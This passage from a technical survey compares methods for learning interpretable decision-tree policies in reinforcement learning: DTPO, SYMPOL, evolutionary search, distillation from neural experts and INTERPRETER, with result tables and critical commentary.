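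4. Fit a new regression tree, with at most 16 leaves, that predicts the targets from the states.
5. Keep the new tree if it improves the policy-gradient objective. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
6. Train the critic on the new data.

Written out, the target for the state at step t is

$$Y_t = \sigma\big(l_t + \eta \nabla L(l_t)\big), \qquad L(l) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\sigma(l_t)_{a_t}}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

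where $l_t$ contains the logarithms of the current action probabilities, σ turns such numbers back into probabilities, η is the learning rate and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The objective is PPO's without its limit on the size of a change.

Suppose a cart can be pushed left or right, and the current tree is one leaf that gives each push a probability of 0.5. Pushing right has an advantage of 1 when the cart is left of centre and −1 when it is right of centre, and pushing left has the opposite advantages. If we apply a learning rate of 1 to each recorded step separately, the target probability of pushing right is 0.73 in every state left of centre and 0.27 in every state right of it. The regression tree fitted to these targets splits at the centre, so the policy gains a useful first test without any gradient for the threshold.

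Every tenth round, DTPO also copies the tree, rounds each leaf of the copy to its most probable action, and measures the copy's return in new episodes. After 1,500 rounds it outputs the best rounded tree. DTPO needs this check because the gradient improves the unrounded policy, which may depend on random choices that rounding removes, as on the three-cell corridor. Training can still head towards such a policy, but DTPO can discard the rounded tree if one from another round scored better.

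Since each round grows the tree from scratch, even the root test can change, which Conservative Q-Improvement and Policy Tree don't allow. But the new tree is fitted only to the latest batch, whereas a neural network's weights retain what it learned from earlier ones. Each DTPO batch therefore has to cover every important part of the task, so Vos and Verwer use large batches and suggest 50,000 steps for harder tasks.

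### Seventeen tasks against VIPER

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER, both limited to 16 leaves, and with the neural networks that DQN and PPO trained. VIPER copied the DQN network. These are average undiscounted returns over three training runs:

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −87.2 | −85.4 | −65.8 | −79.2 |
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| CartPole with swing-up | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
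| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Blackjack | −23.0 | −25.3 | −22.5 | −24.6 |
| Frozen lake 4×4 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Frozen lake 8×8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Frozen lake 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Stock ordering | 9,659 | 8,606 | 9,658 | 10,153 |
| 3D navigation | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Computer network 1 | 1,709 | 1,610 | 1,708 | 1,676 |
| Computer network 2 | 1,727 | 1,678 | 1,727 | 1,784 |
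| Computer network, tree-shaped | 4,843 | 5,412 | 4,840 | 5,506 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Traffic lights | 28.2 | 26.3 | 29.8 | −37.2 |
| Two-switch pattern | 997 | 1,000 | 997 | 488 |

VIPER has the higher average on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and only six exceed twice their standard error. DTPO leads on four of those six.

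Three of the four are weak evidence about copying because VIPER had a poor expert to copy. On 3D navigation, the tiger task and the tree-shaped network, its DQN expert did much worse than the PPO network, and VIPER's tree did about as badly as the expert. In 2023, Vos and Verwer gave VIPER an optimal expert, and it solved a harsher version of 3D navigation perfectly. A user with a good PPO network could have copied that instead of the DQN expert.

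Tic-tac-toe is the only clear case of the imitation gap in the table. The DQN expert scored 0.98 and its 16-leaf copy scored 0.67, but DTPO found a tree that scored 0.86 under the same size limit.

DTPO's two clear losses have different causes. On the 12×12 lake, the only reward is at the end of a long, slippery path, and PPO's network failed there too. On the pendulum, PPO's network did very well and VIPER found a good tree with 16 leaves, so neither policy gradients in general nor the size limit can explain DTPO's score of −628. Vos and Verwer acknowledge that DTPO can get stuck in local optima and suggest replaying old experience and exploring more.

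A second experiment varied the number of leaves and kept the best of six runs at each size. Four leaves were enough for CartPole and eight for the smallest lake. DTPO beat VIPER on the swing-up task at 16 to 128 leaves, although its average in the table is lower than VIPER's at 16 leaves. Both results could be true if DTPO's runs vary more, because keeping the best of six favours a method with occasional good runs.

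DTPO's critic is a neural network with two layers of 64 units, which the user discards after training. A full run takes 15 million environment steps, compared with 10 million for each network and an estimated 14.7 million for VIPER including its expert. DTPO finished in about 0.6 to 2.2 hours per task and VIPER in 4 to 8. Most of VIPER's time went into training DQN, though, and Vos and Verwer say their code for it was not optimised.

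### SYMPOL: hard tests forward, approximate gradients backward

SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues, adjusts the thresholds by gradient. It starts with a complete tree of depth 7 and stores it in matrices. Each internal node has a row of scores and a row of thresholds, with one entry per input. The node tests the input with the highest score against that input's threshold.

Suppose the robot is at (2,1) and a node has scores of 0.4 for the column and 1.3 for the row, with thresholds of 2.5 and 0.5. The row has the higher score, so the node compares y = 1 with 0.5. It applies the logistic function to the difference, gets 0.62, and rounds that to 1. The robot takes one path, as in an ordinary tree, and SYMPOL can write the output as a sum over leaves in which all terms but one are 0.

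The rounding would make the true gradient 0, so SYMPOL ignores it during the backward pass and uses the slope of the logistic function, here 0.24. This is called the straight-through estimator. The row's threshold and the scores of both inputs then have gradients. A node can switch to testing a different input because the score of the input it isn't using also has a gradient.

The tree that acts is therefore always hard, but the gradient comes from a slightly different function, so a step along it is not guaranteed to raise the return. For example, the smooth slope does not show that the robot's return collapses once its column threshold drops below 2.

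A changed test near the root can also reroute most states at once, so Marton and colleagues altered PPO to steady the training:

- The number of steps collected per round doubles repeatedly until it is 128 times the starting value. Early rounds are short, which lets the policy change quickly, and late rounds cover more of what a good policy encounters.
- The batch size for each gradient grows at the same rate, which reduces noise.
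- Weight decay pulls the scores and leaf values towards 0, so that no early choice becomes too entrenched to reverse. It doesn't apply to thresholds, whose size has no such meaning.
- The critic is a separate neural network.

They removed each change in turn and averaged the results over five control tasks, on a scale where the best version scores about 1:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.99 |
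| No weight decay | 0.87 |
| Fixed number of steps per round | 0.60 |
| Fixed batch size | 0.37 |
| Same architecture for actor and critic | 0.08 |

The last row is plausible because a tree needs far more leaves to represent values accurately than to represent a good policy, so a critic with the same tree structure as the actor probably gives advantage estimates that are too crude to learn from.

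### Returns, sizes and the loss from conversion

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with a neural network, a soft tree, and hard trees made from each. The distilled trees copy 25 recorded episodes of the network. The table gives the average return over five training runs with five test episodes each, and the average number of nodes including leaves:

| Policy | CartPole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Pendulum | Nodes |
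|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 | 50.5 |
| Network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 | |
| Distilled, depth 5 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 | 60.3 |
| Distilled, depth 8 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 | 291.6 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 | |
| Soft tree, rounded | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 | 16.5 |

SYMPOL's trees can have up to 255 nodes, but only about 50 remain once the program removes tests whose answer is already certain. About 25 of those nodes are tests, which is still more than most people could work through by hand. The rounded soft trees are much smaller, but most of them don't work.

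To measure the loss from conversion, Marton and colleagues compare each trained model's validation return with the test return of the final tree, and divide the difference by the standard deviation (Cohen's d). The average is 3.4 for distilled trees of depth 5, 2.5 for depth 8 and 3.1 for rounded soft trees. SYMPOL's average is −0.02, with a gain on the mountain car cancelling small losses on the lander and the pendulum. The neural network has a value of 0.31 although it undergoes no conversion, but values around 3 are much larger than this ordinary variation.

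A tree that loses nothing in conversion may still perform poorly. On the lunar lander, the SYMPOL trees scored −9 in validation, compared with 256 for the network. They beat the distilled trees, but none of these hard trees could land reliably. The best evidence for SYMPOL comes from the pendulum, where it scored −323 with 56 nodes, against −854 for a distilled tree with 388. That comparison was weak, though, because the only distillation method in it was cloning from 25 recordings. VIPER, as Marton and colleagues ran it, can't handle continuous actions like the pendulum's. On the three tasks where they could run VIPER, it scored about the same as cloning.

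SYMPOL also did well on five small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection, scoring between 0.94 and 0.96. Distilled trees of depth 8 matched or beat it on three. On one of the other two, where the agent has to find a gap in a strip of lava, the neural network scored only 0.76 and the tree distilled from it 0.80, while SYMPOL scored 0.95.

Each SYMPOL run used a million environment steps, a fifteenth as many as DTPO, and took about 30 seconds on the faster simulators. But Marton and colleagues first tried up to 60 combinations of settings for each task, so the total computation was much greater than for one run. DTPO used the same settings for all 17 tasks.

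### Later work

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a rerun of either method. Marton's thesis describes the SYMPOL experiments again, but he is the first author of the original paper. The two methods have not been compared directly either. In separate experiments, DTPO scored 494 on CartPole and −85 on Acrobot, and SYMPOL scored 500 and −80. DTPO's trees had at most 31 nodes, while SYMPOL's averaged 39 on CartPole and 79 on Acrobot. The pendulum tasks differ because DTPO's version has only two actions.

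Trees with oblique tests can score better. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) encodes such a tree as a network that needs no approximate gradient when the actions are discrete. For each test, one unit outputs the weighted sum if it is positive, another outputs its absolute value if it is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. Each leaf adds up all these units except those that contradict its own path. The leaf that the tree would choose omits only zeros, while every other leaf omits at least one positive number, so the chosen leaf always has the highest total.

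With PPO, this method averaged 252 on the lunar lander, against 245 for a network with the same number of weights. Another oblique method, which does use straight-through gradients, scored 184. ICCT, an axis-aligned method with straight-through gradients, scored −85, close to SYMPOL's result. This suggests that testing only one input at a time lowers the score more on this task than the approximate gradient does. That restriction can't be the whole explanation, because VIPER's axis-aligned trees scored 87 in the same comparison, so better axis-aligned trees exist than the gradient methods found. Panda and colleagues didn't run DTPO or SYMPOL. Their trees are also much harder to read, because with eight inputs each test has nine numbers, and a full tree of depth 5 has 279.

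*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) adds a training penalty that pushes each node of a soft tree to put most of its weight on a few inputs, to make the tree easier to read. On a scale from 0 (equal weights) to 1 (a single input), the average node in a representative CartPole run rose from 0.13 to 0.72, and the agent still succeeded in every final test episode. The robot's node, with weights of 2 and −5, would score 0.18. Rounding a more concentrated node should lose less performance, but Yang keeps the soft branches in the final policy, so the experiments don't measure how much would still be lost. They also used only two seeds per task.

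## Can evolutionary search find good control trees?

Evolutionary search needs no gradient because it changes trees at random, runs each one in the simulator and keeps those with higher returns. If a small change to a threshold makes the return collapse, the search discards that tree.

*Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2020) uses evolution to search for useful tests and Q-learning to find an action for each leaf. Custode's thesis, *Evolutionary Optimization of Decision Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives the details and extends the method.

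### From a list of integers to a tree

The search works on lists of integers, and a grammar translates each list into a tree. This technique, grammatical evolution, guarantees that every completed translation is a proper tree. The grammar lists the permitted ways to fill in each placeholder. A small one for the robot on its twelve tiles could look like this:

| Placeholder | Option 0 | Option 1 | Option 2 |
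|---|---|---|---|
| TREE | if TEST then BRANCH else BRANCH | | |
| TEST | x < XVALUE | y < YVALUE | |
| BRANCH | leaf | TREE | |
| XVALUE | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| YVALUE | 0.5 | 1.5 | |

Translation starts from TREE and always fills in the first open placeholder. The next integer in the list, divided by the number of options, leaves a remainder that picks the option. The list 12, 5, 9, 6, 2 translates as follows:

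1. TREE has one option, so 12 leaves remainder 0 and gives "if TEST then BRANCH else BRANCH".
2. TEST has two options. 5 leaves remainder 1, which gives "y < YVALUE".
3. YVALUE has two options. 9 leaves remainder 1, which gives 1.5.
4. The first BRANCH has two options. 6 leaves remainder 0, which gives a leaf.
5. The second BRANCH also becomes a leaf, because 2 leaves remainder 0.

The result is a tree with the single test y < 1.5 and two empty leaves. If the leaves get the actions up and right, this is the one-test tree that docks in five moves.

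Mutation replaces some of the integers with random ones, with widely varying effects. Changing 6 to 14 does nothing, because both are even. Changing 5 to 8 makes the tree test the column instead of the row. The 9 is then used to pick from three values instead of two, which gives 0.5. No choice of leaf actions gets the robot to the dock with the test x < 0.5, so this one change makes the best tree useless. Changing the final 2 to 3 starts a second test, and the list runs out before the tree is complete. Custode gives such lists a fitness of −1,000, far below anything a working tree would score. The real lists have 100 or 1,024 integers, which is usually more than a tree needs.

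In each generation, the algorithm picks parents by drawing small random groups and taking the best member of each. It mutates them, sometimes after swapping the ends of two lists, and replaces a parent only if an offspring scores higher.

### Q-learning fills the leaves

To score a tree, the algorithm gives every leaf a table of Q-values and lets the tree act for several episodes. If leaf i takes action a, earns reward r and the next state falls into leaf j, the update is

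$$Q_i(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(a')\right]$$

where α is the learning rate. The tree's fitness is its average return over these episodes. Offspring inherit only the integers, so each new tree learns its leaf actions from scratch.

In the lower leaf of the robot's one-test tree, Q-learning settles on a value of 0.682 for going up and 0.614 for going right, so it keeps the correct action. It won't always choose correctly, because the leaves have the same averaging problem that Kohler and colleagues found in IBMDPs. Evolution reduces the effect of this problem by ranking trees on the rewards they collected and ignoring the Q-values, but a good set of tests can still lose if its leaves learn poor actions.

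Evolution can also choose the actions if they are included in the grammar. Custode tested this with the same settings, using ten runs for each method. On the lunar lander, evolution alone solved the task in six runs, compared with ten for the two-level method. On CartPole with axis-aligned tests, it solved the task in five runs, again compared with ten, although its trees had all scored the maximum in training. In the other three comparisons, Q-learning made no significant difference. On the mountain car with oblique tests, evolution alone solved the task in eight runs and the two-level method in five, but with only ten runs each, this difference could be due to chance.

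Q-learning may help on the lander because there are more ways to label the leaves with actions. A tree with five leaves and four actions has 4⁵ = 1,024 labellings, while a CartPole tree with three leaves and two actions has eight.

### Scores and costs on three tasks

A task counts as solved if the average return over 100 test episodes reaches 475 on CartPole, −110 on the mountain car or 200 on the lunar lander. The episode counts below are the population size times the number of generations times the number of episodes per evaluation.

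| Task and type of test | Mean test return (standard deviation) | Runs solved | Tests in the best-scoring tree | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, axis-aligned | 497 (5) | 10 of 10 | 2 | 200,000 |
| CartPole, oblique | 496 (12) | 9 of 10 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Mountain car, axis-aligned | −108 (6) | 7 of 10 | 6 | 2 million |
| Mountain car, oblique | −110 (4) | 5 of 10 | 2 | 4 million |
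| Lunar lander, oblique | 213 (19) | 10 of 10 | 4 | 0.6 to 10 million |

The lander's count is a range because a tree's evaluation stops once its average score over 30 episodes falls below its average over the previous 30.

The best CartPole tree is very easy to read. It pushes the cart left if the pole's angular velocity is below 0.074 and its angle is below 0.022, and right otherwise. It achieved the maximum score of 500.

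The best axis-aligned tree for the mountain car from ten runs scored −101.7, which Custode calls a new state of the art. That is less than one time step better than the previous best on the public leaderboard, −102.6. The tree is also larger than it needs to be. Two of its six tests produce a sensible rule, which is to push left while the car rolls left, except near the left edge, and otherwise to push right. The other four only make the car push left in one narrow strip at low speed. Fitness depends only on return, so there is no penalty for extra tests. After training, Custode removes nodes that no state visits and merges leaves with the same action, but these four tests remain because they affect the car's behaviour.

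Custode measures readability with a score originally designed for short mathematical formulas, and a lower score means easier to read. For the mountain car, the two oblique tests score 46.8 and the six axis-aligned ones score 106.8. Most people would probably rather read six comparisons than two weighted sums, and Custode concedes that the score can't make fine distinctions between small models.

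Custode and Iacca added a pandemic-control task to the 2023 journal version and again report competitive results.

### Continuous actions

A leaf can choose from a short list of actions, but some tasks require a number, such as how hard to push. Custode handles this by evolving a population of trees together with a population of action sets. Each set contains eight concrete actions, and Q-learning decides which one each leaf uses. In every generation the algorithm pairs 200 trees with 100 action sets, so it tests each tree about once and each set about twice. An action set's fitness is the average over its pairs. The next generation of sets comes from normal distributions fitted to the ten best.

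The action sets settle early, which helps here because a tree's behaviour would change unpredictably if its actions kept changing. In an evolutionary algorithm, settling early would normally be a flaw. The extra population needs almost no extra simulation, since the trees have to be evaluated anyway.

All ten runs solved both test tasks. On the continuous mountain car, where using force reduces the reward, the best tree tests only whether the car is rolling left. If it is, the tree pushes left with a force of 0.07, and otherwise it pushes right with a force of 0.22. This tree scored 98.8, and the ten runs averaged 98.1.

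On the continuous lander, the runs averaged 239, and the best tree scored 253 with five oblique tests. Two of those tests have no effect because they only choose among three leaves whose outputs are all too small to start an engine. The clean-up step can't remove these tests because it merges leaves only if their actions are identical, and the three leaves output different numbers.

Custode notes another limit, that each leaf outputs a constant. Unlike most engineered controllers, the trees therefore can't push harder as the pole leans further. Genetic programming can evolve equations that do this, but equations are a different kind of policy.

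### Keeping many trees

An ordinary evolutionary run returns one tree and doesn't show what a smaller tree could have achieved. Quality-diversity search keeps a collection of trees. Its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible trees into cells by features such as size and keeps only the best tree in each cell. A new tree competes only with the tree in its own cell, so a two-test tree can survive even if a ten-test tree earns more reward.

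*Quality Diversity Evolutionary Learning of Decision Trees* (Ferigo, Custode and Iacca, 2022) applied quality-diversity search to the two-level method on two control tasks, with cells that separate trees by complexity and behaviour. Their 2023 follow-up, *Quality–diversity optimization of decision trees for interpretable reinforcement learning*, reports that MAP-Elites and a variant of it can converge significantly faster than searches that pursue reward alone. This can happen because a mediocre tree with an unusual structure may be one mutation away from a good one, and an ordinary search would have discarded it.

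Diversity also helps in choosing a tree size, because one quality-diversity run can return a good tree for each size. Conservative Q-Improvement needs separate runs to produce trees of different sizes.

### Starting from a neural expert

All these searches start from random trees, which can be very poor starting points. In the mountain car task, every tree that fails to reach the top within 200 steps scores −200, so a near miss scores the same as a hopeless tree. Starting from a tree that copies an expert gives the search something to improve.

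In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees for Discrete Action Systems*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) build control trees in two stages. First, they label 10,000 states with a neural network's actions and grow a tree greedily. Each test in the tree is a nonlinear formula, and an evolutionary algorithm searches for the simplest formula that separates the actions well enough. Then they keep the formulas' structure and use a genetic algorithm to adjust only the weights and thresholds, maximising the average return over 20 episodes.

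The lander shows how much the second stage adds. Dhebar and colleagues took a tree with 26 rules, cut it off at different depths and re-optimised each version:

| Rules kept | Return as copied | Return after re-optimising | Episodes completed, before | Episodes completed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1,676 | −134 | 0% | 48% |
| 4 | 43 | 231 | 51% | 96% |
| 7 | 54 | 235 | 82% | 99% |
| 13 | 56 | 183 | 79% | 93% |
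| 26 | 169 | 215 | 93% | 94% |

The network itself scored between 241 and 247 and had a 94% completion rate. With four rules, tuning the numbers in the same formulas to maximize return, rather than to match the network, raises the return by 188. This measures the imitation gap more cleanly than most comparisons do, because the tree's size and structure stay fixed. It probably understates the gap, since the structure still comes from imitation.

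The largest trees improved less and finally performed worse than the four-rule tree. A 26-rule tree can represent nearly any policy that its top four rules can, so the genetic algorithm was probably less effective at optimizing the larger number of weights.

Agreement with the expert also predicted performance poorly. At depth 6, trees fitted to the expert's natural mix of states matched 82% of its actions and completed 48% of episodes. Trees fitted to data with equal numbers of each action matched 72% of its actions but completed 93% of episodes.

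In a task where a five-link arm has to lift its tip, Dhebar and colleagues fitted the first stage with two optimisers, which took 15 and 1,092 seconds. After the second stage, the resulting trees completed 96% and 99% of episodes respectively, compared with 89% for the network. The first stage apparently needs to find only a rough structure. The tree from the faster optimiser used only one of its four rules. That rule involves two of the ten inputs and completed 99% of episodes on its own.

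The variation that Dhebar and colleagues report comes from repeated tests of one trained tree, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. Custode, who had access to the four-rule lander tree, reports a score of only 133 for it, well below the published 231, though rounded coefficients could explain the drop. These rules also aren't easy to read. The CartPole tree has a single rule, but it divides the cart's position by the square of the pole's angle.

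*Evolving interpretable decision trees for reinforcement learning* (Costa, Pérez-Aracil and colleagues, 2024) presents MENS-DT-RL, in which the second stage can also change the tests. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees* (Costa, 2025) describes the method in three steps. DAgger first copies a neural network into trees. A procedure called Reward Pruning then shrinks the trees without reducing performance, and an evolutionary search uses them as its starting population.

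The method solved the mountain car with seven nodes (three tests and four leaves), while Custode's best-scoring axis-aligned tree has 13. The method also reached a 90% success rate on the lander and matched the best neural networks on a crop-fertilisation task. These results come from the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much evolution added to the pruned copies. Pruning alone could account for much of the reduction in size, as it did for Ringer and Tokic's CartPole tree.

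### Evolving rule lists directly

The grammar makes mutations erratic, because one changed integer can alter the meaning of all those after it. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid this by mutating the policy itself. Their policy is an ordered list of rules. Each rule combines one or more threshold tests with an action, the first rule whose tests all hold decides, and a default action covers everything else. Custode's two-test CartPole tree would become:

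- If the angular velocity is above 0.074, go right.
- If the angle is above 0.022, go right.
- Otherwise, go left.

A mutation changes one test or one action, or adds or removes a rule. Crossover joins the first few rules of one list to the later rules of another. The method doesn't use Q-learning, so evolution also chooses the actions. The user can cap the number of rules, and the fitness function, unlike Custode's, subtracts a penalty for complexity.

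BASIL also keeps a quality-diversity archive, sorted by the length of the list and the average of its thresholds. The average is a strange choice because it combines numbers with different units, such as metres and radians. Two lists with the same average could behave very differently.

Shahnazari and colleagues report that their evolutionary method, BASIL, finds compact policies that perform comparably to deep reinforcement learning on CartPole, mountain car and Acrobot after only seconds of search. These tasks are small and have few actions, so evolution has few ways of assigning actions to try. Custode's results suggest that choosing actions by evolution alone becomes unreliable on the lunar lander, which isn't among BASIL's three tasks.

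### Paying for the freedom from gradients and models

Evolution needs only a score for each tree, so it can work with simulators that weren't designed for machine learning. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca, 2025) connected the two-level method to a commercial simulation program. In one of its two problems, a fictional company decides whether to make or outsource each order. An order delivered on time earns 100, a late one earns 50, and outsourcing guarantees on-time delivery but costs 30. Considered alone, an order is therefore worth outsourcing if its risk of delay exceeds 60%. The problem is hard because each order made in-house also delays the others, and production and travel times are random. An exact solver like OMDT would need all of this as a table of transition probabilities.

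The other problem is factory scheduling, and the study includes a real case from the production of laser-cutting machines. Genetti and colleagues found that on both problems the trees were competitive with heuristics, general-purpose search and reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

Evolutionary search needs a great many simulations. A CartPole run of 200,000 episodes can take up to 100 million steps, compared with 15 million for DTPO and one million for a single SYMPOL run. On the mountain car, the axis-aligned search can take up to 400 million. Custode acknowledges that the search often needs significantly more episodes than competing methods. Trees can be evaluated in parallel, though, and the continuous-action experiments used 20 processor cores for at most six hours each. A good starting point also helps. On the lander, Dhebar and colleagues' best four-rule tree reached a return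 of 200 after about 25 generations.

Variation between runs further increases the number of episodes needed. On the mountain car task, half the runs with oblique tests failed. A user who wanted a 94% chance of at least one success would need four runs, or 16 million episodes.

The fitness scores are also noisy. On CartPole and the mountain car, each score averages only ten episodes, during which the leaves are still learning and 5% of actions are random. An offspring replaces its parent only if it beats the parent's recorded score, so a lucky evaluation can keep a mediocre tree in the population for many generations. This may partly explain why the lander trees averaged 256 in training and 213 in testing, though the drop may be smaller, since another table in the thesis gives the average test score as 246. Re-testing each survivor on new episodes would reduce the problem but require even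 more simulations.

A failed run is also hard to interpret because an evolutionary search, unlike an exact solver, gives no limit on how much better another tree could be. Custode found no settings that let axis-aligned trees land reliably, and says it isn't clear whether any exist.

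## Do trees still work when the input is an image or has many features?

On the lunar lander, Custode's search succeeded with oblique tests but not with axis-aligned ones. The kind of test allowed in a tree can therefore matter as much as the search method, especially when the input is an image or has many features.

### One rule with 31 leaves or two

In a simple game, a ball falls towards a paddle. Each has one of N horizontal positions, and the correct policy is to move right if the ball is to the right of the paddle and left otherwise. An axis-aligned tree that takes the two positions as input needs 2N − 1 leaves to reproduce this rule exactly.

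Each leaf of such a tree covers a range of ball positions combined with a range of paddle positions. A leaf that contains both "ball 3, paddle 3" and "ball 7, paddle 7", where the rule moves left, also contains "ball 7, paddle 3", where the rule moves right. The N situations with equal positions therefore need N separate leaves. The N − 1 situations where the ball is exactly one step to the right of the paddle also need separate leaves, because a leaf with "ball 4, paddle 3" and "ball 8, paddle 7" would also contain "ball 4, paddle 7", where the rule moves left.

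With 16 positions, the tree has 31 leaves, and with the 160 columns of an Atari screen, it has 319. If the tree can test the ball's position minus the paddle's, it needs only one test and two leaves, regardless of the number of positions.

A tree can be smaller if it only has to earn reward. Suppose the paddle is so wide that either move is fine when the ball is within one position of its centre. Eight leaves are then enough for 16 positions, because two tests find which quarter of the row the ball is in and a third compares the paddle's position with the middle of that quarter. A tree that has to match an exact expert everywhere still needs all 31 leaves.

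### Why one pixel says little

A typical Atari network receives four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels, which is 28,224 numbers. CART could choose thresholds for these numbers, but a test on one pixel only shows whether something bright covers that spot.

If the ball fills one of 16 pixels in a row, each pixel test checks only whether the ball is at that pixel. Finding the ball can take 15 tests, compared with four if the tree tests its coordinate, and the tree then has to find the paddle too. A pixel's value also can't distinguish the ball from anything else of the same brightness. A tree for a visual task therefore needs better inputs, which a person or another system has to produce.

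### INTERPRETER: objects and their differences

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, extended the standard Atari environments with a tool that turns each frame into a list of objects. INTERPRETER, a distillation method from Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, gives its trees the objects' current and previous coordinates, which the tool reads from the game's memory. It works in four steps:

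1. Drop every input that never changes, such as the paddles' horizontal positions in Pong. In Seaquest, where a submarine fights sharks and rescues divers, this cuts the inputs from 172 to 54.
2. Add the difference between every pair of remaining inputs. For Seaquest, there are 1,431 such pairs.
3. Run ten rounds of DAgger with 10,000 steps each and fit the trees with CART, capping the number of leaves. If the expert has Q-values and discrete actions, use VIPER's weights as well.
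4. Keep the best tree and rewrite it as a short Python program of if-else statements.

CART can search for splits as usual, because each difference between two inputs is another column in its table. The tests are oblique only in a narrow sense, since each uses at most two inputs, with weights of 1 and −1.

Kohler and colleagues tested trees with 16 to 64 nodes, counting leaves, on classic control tasks, eight Atari games and four simulated robots. They ran each experiment three to five times and divided each tree's return by its expert's. With 16 nodes, the trees could outperform their experts on classic control and on three of the games (Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders). With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the experts on six of the eight games. But some of the experts were weak. The DQN networks for classic control hadn't converged, and the trees copied from them also did poorly.

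On the robot tasks, the trees matched the experts for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper. On HalfCheetah, INTERPRETER succeeded with about 32 leaves, while Ringer and Tokic's much larger axis-aligned tree performed well below the network it copied. This suggests that difference tests help on HalfCheetah, but the two studies copied different experts.

The ablations, in which Kohler and colleagues removed one component at a time, gave three results:

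- Without the difference tests, no tree came close to the expert on the Atari games, even with many nodes.
- Without the first step, the returns fell sharply. On games with up to 200 inputs, the program ran out of memory, and Kohler and colleagues recorded a random policy's score. This shows that the step is necessary for fitting the trees on these games, and says little about whether it improves them.
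- VIPER's weights made no difference, unlike in Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment. The Atari experts had no Q-values, so this test computed the weights from their action probabilities.

A larger 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues had less favourable results. They distilled experts into about 40,000 small policies, including linear policies, trees and small networks, though only about 400 of these were for Atari. Even with the best imitation method, the small policies performed worse on average than the experts on the object-based Atari games and the simulated robots. Trees tended to do better than the other kinds on Atari. The average includes very small policies, so it doesn't contradict INTERPRETER's best results, but it makes them look less typical.

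### Tennis: the right test was available

Kohler and colleagues found no tree of up to 64 nodes that matched the expert on Tennis. The players switch ends in this game, and the agent needs different strategies above and below the net. Kohler and colleagues distilled a separate 32-node tree for each end and chose between them by hand. This combination outperformed single trees with 32 and 64 nodes.

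The rule that chooses between the two trees tests whether the player's vertical position minus the opponent's is above 0. INTERPRETER already gave CART this difference as an input. A single tree with that test at the root would have had 65 nodes, only one more than the largest tree tried, so the size limit explains little of the failure. Greedy splitting probably explains more, because the right root test may not help much until the tree has several more splits on each side. Training the two trees on separate data may also have helped.

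### What the tests mean

Kohler and colleagues argue that differences stay easy to understand because they represent distances along one axis. Many do, such as the player's vertical position minus the ball's. But INTERPRETER subtracts every input from every other, and CART picks whichever difference splits the data best. The published Seaquest program has a test on a shark's vertical position minus a submarine's previous horizontal position. The Pong program, which scores 15.5 out of a possible 21, has one on the ball's horizontal position minus its vertical position. A person can calculate these differences, but it's hard to say what they mean.

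Kohler and colleagues trained a tree to copy a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The tree reproduced every action, but it used tests such as "nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5", which subtract days from an amount of fertiliser. The original rule, a list of three dates, is much easier to read. Allowing differences only between inputs with the same unit would prevent such tests, but someone would have to label the units.

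Nineteen machine learning practitioners rated four types of policy, and INTERPRETER's Pong program scored highest for explainability, interpretability and trust. They were told they didn't have to read the policies carefully, so the ratings reflect first impressions. The study didn't test whether participants could predict the program's next move.

Named objects do make a program easier to correct. The Seaquest expert earned its reward by shooting enemies and rarely brought divers to the surface, and the tree copied this. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the tree that sends the submarine up when it has a diver, which raised the share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

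An edit like this can only use objects on the list. Kohler and colleagues note that if Seaquest's list lacks the oxygen bar, no policy can learn to surface for air. In Ms. Pac-Man, an extractor may treat the walls as background, although the agent needs them to find its way. The choice of objects is human knowledge, although Kohler and colleagues describe INTERPRETER as free of human priors. People also had to work out where each game stores the objects in memory, and a robot with a camera has no such memory to read.

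### ORCAID: formulas in the leaves

When the actions are numbers, such as robot motor forces, a tree with constant leaves can output only as many different actions as it has leaves. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) copies continuous-action policies into oblique rules with a linear formula for each motor.

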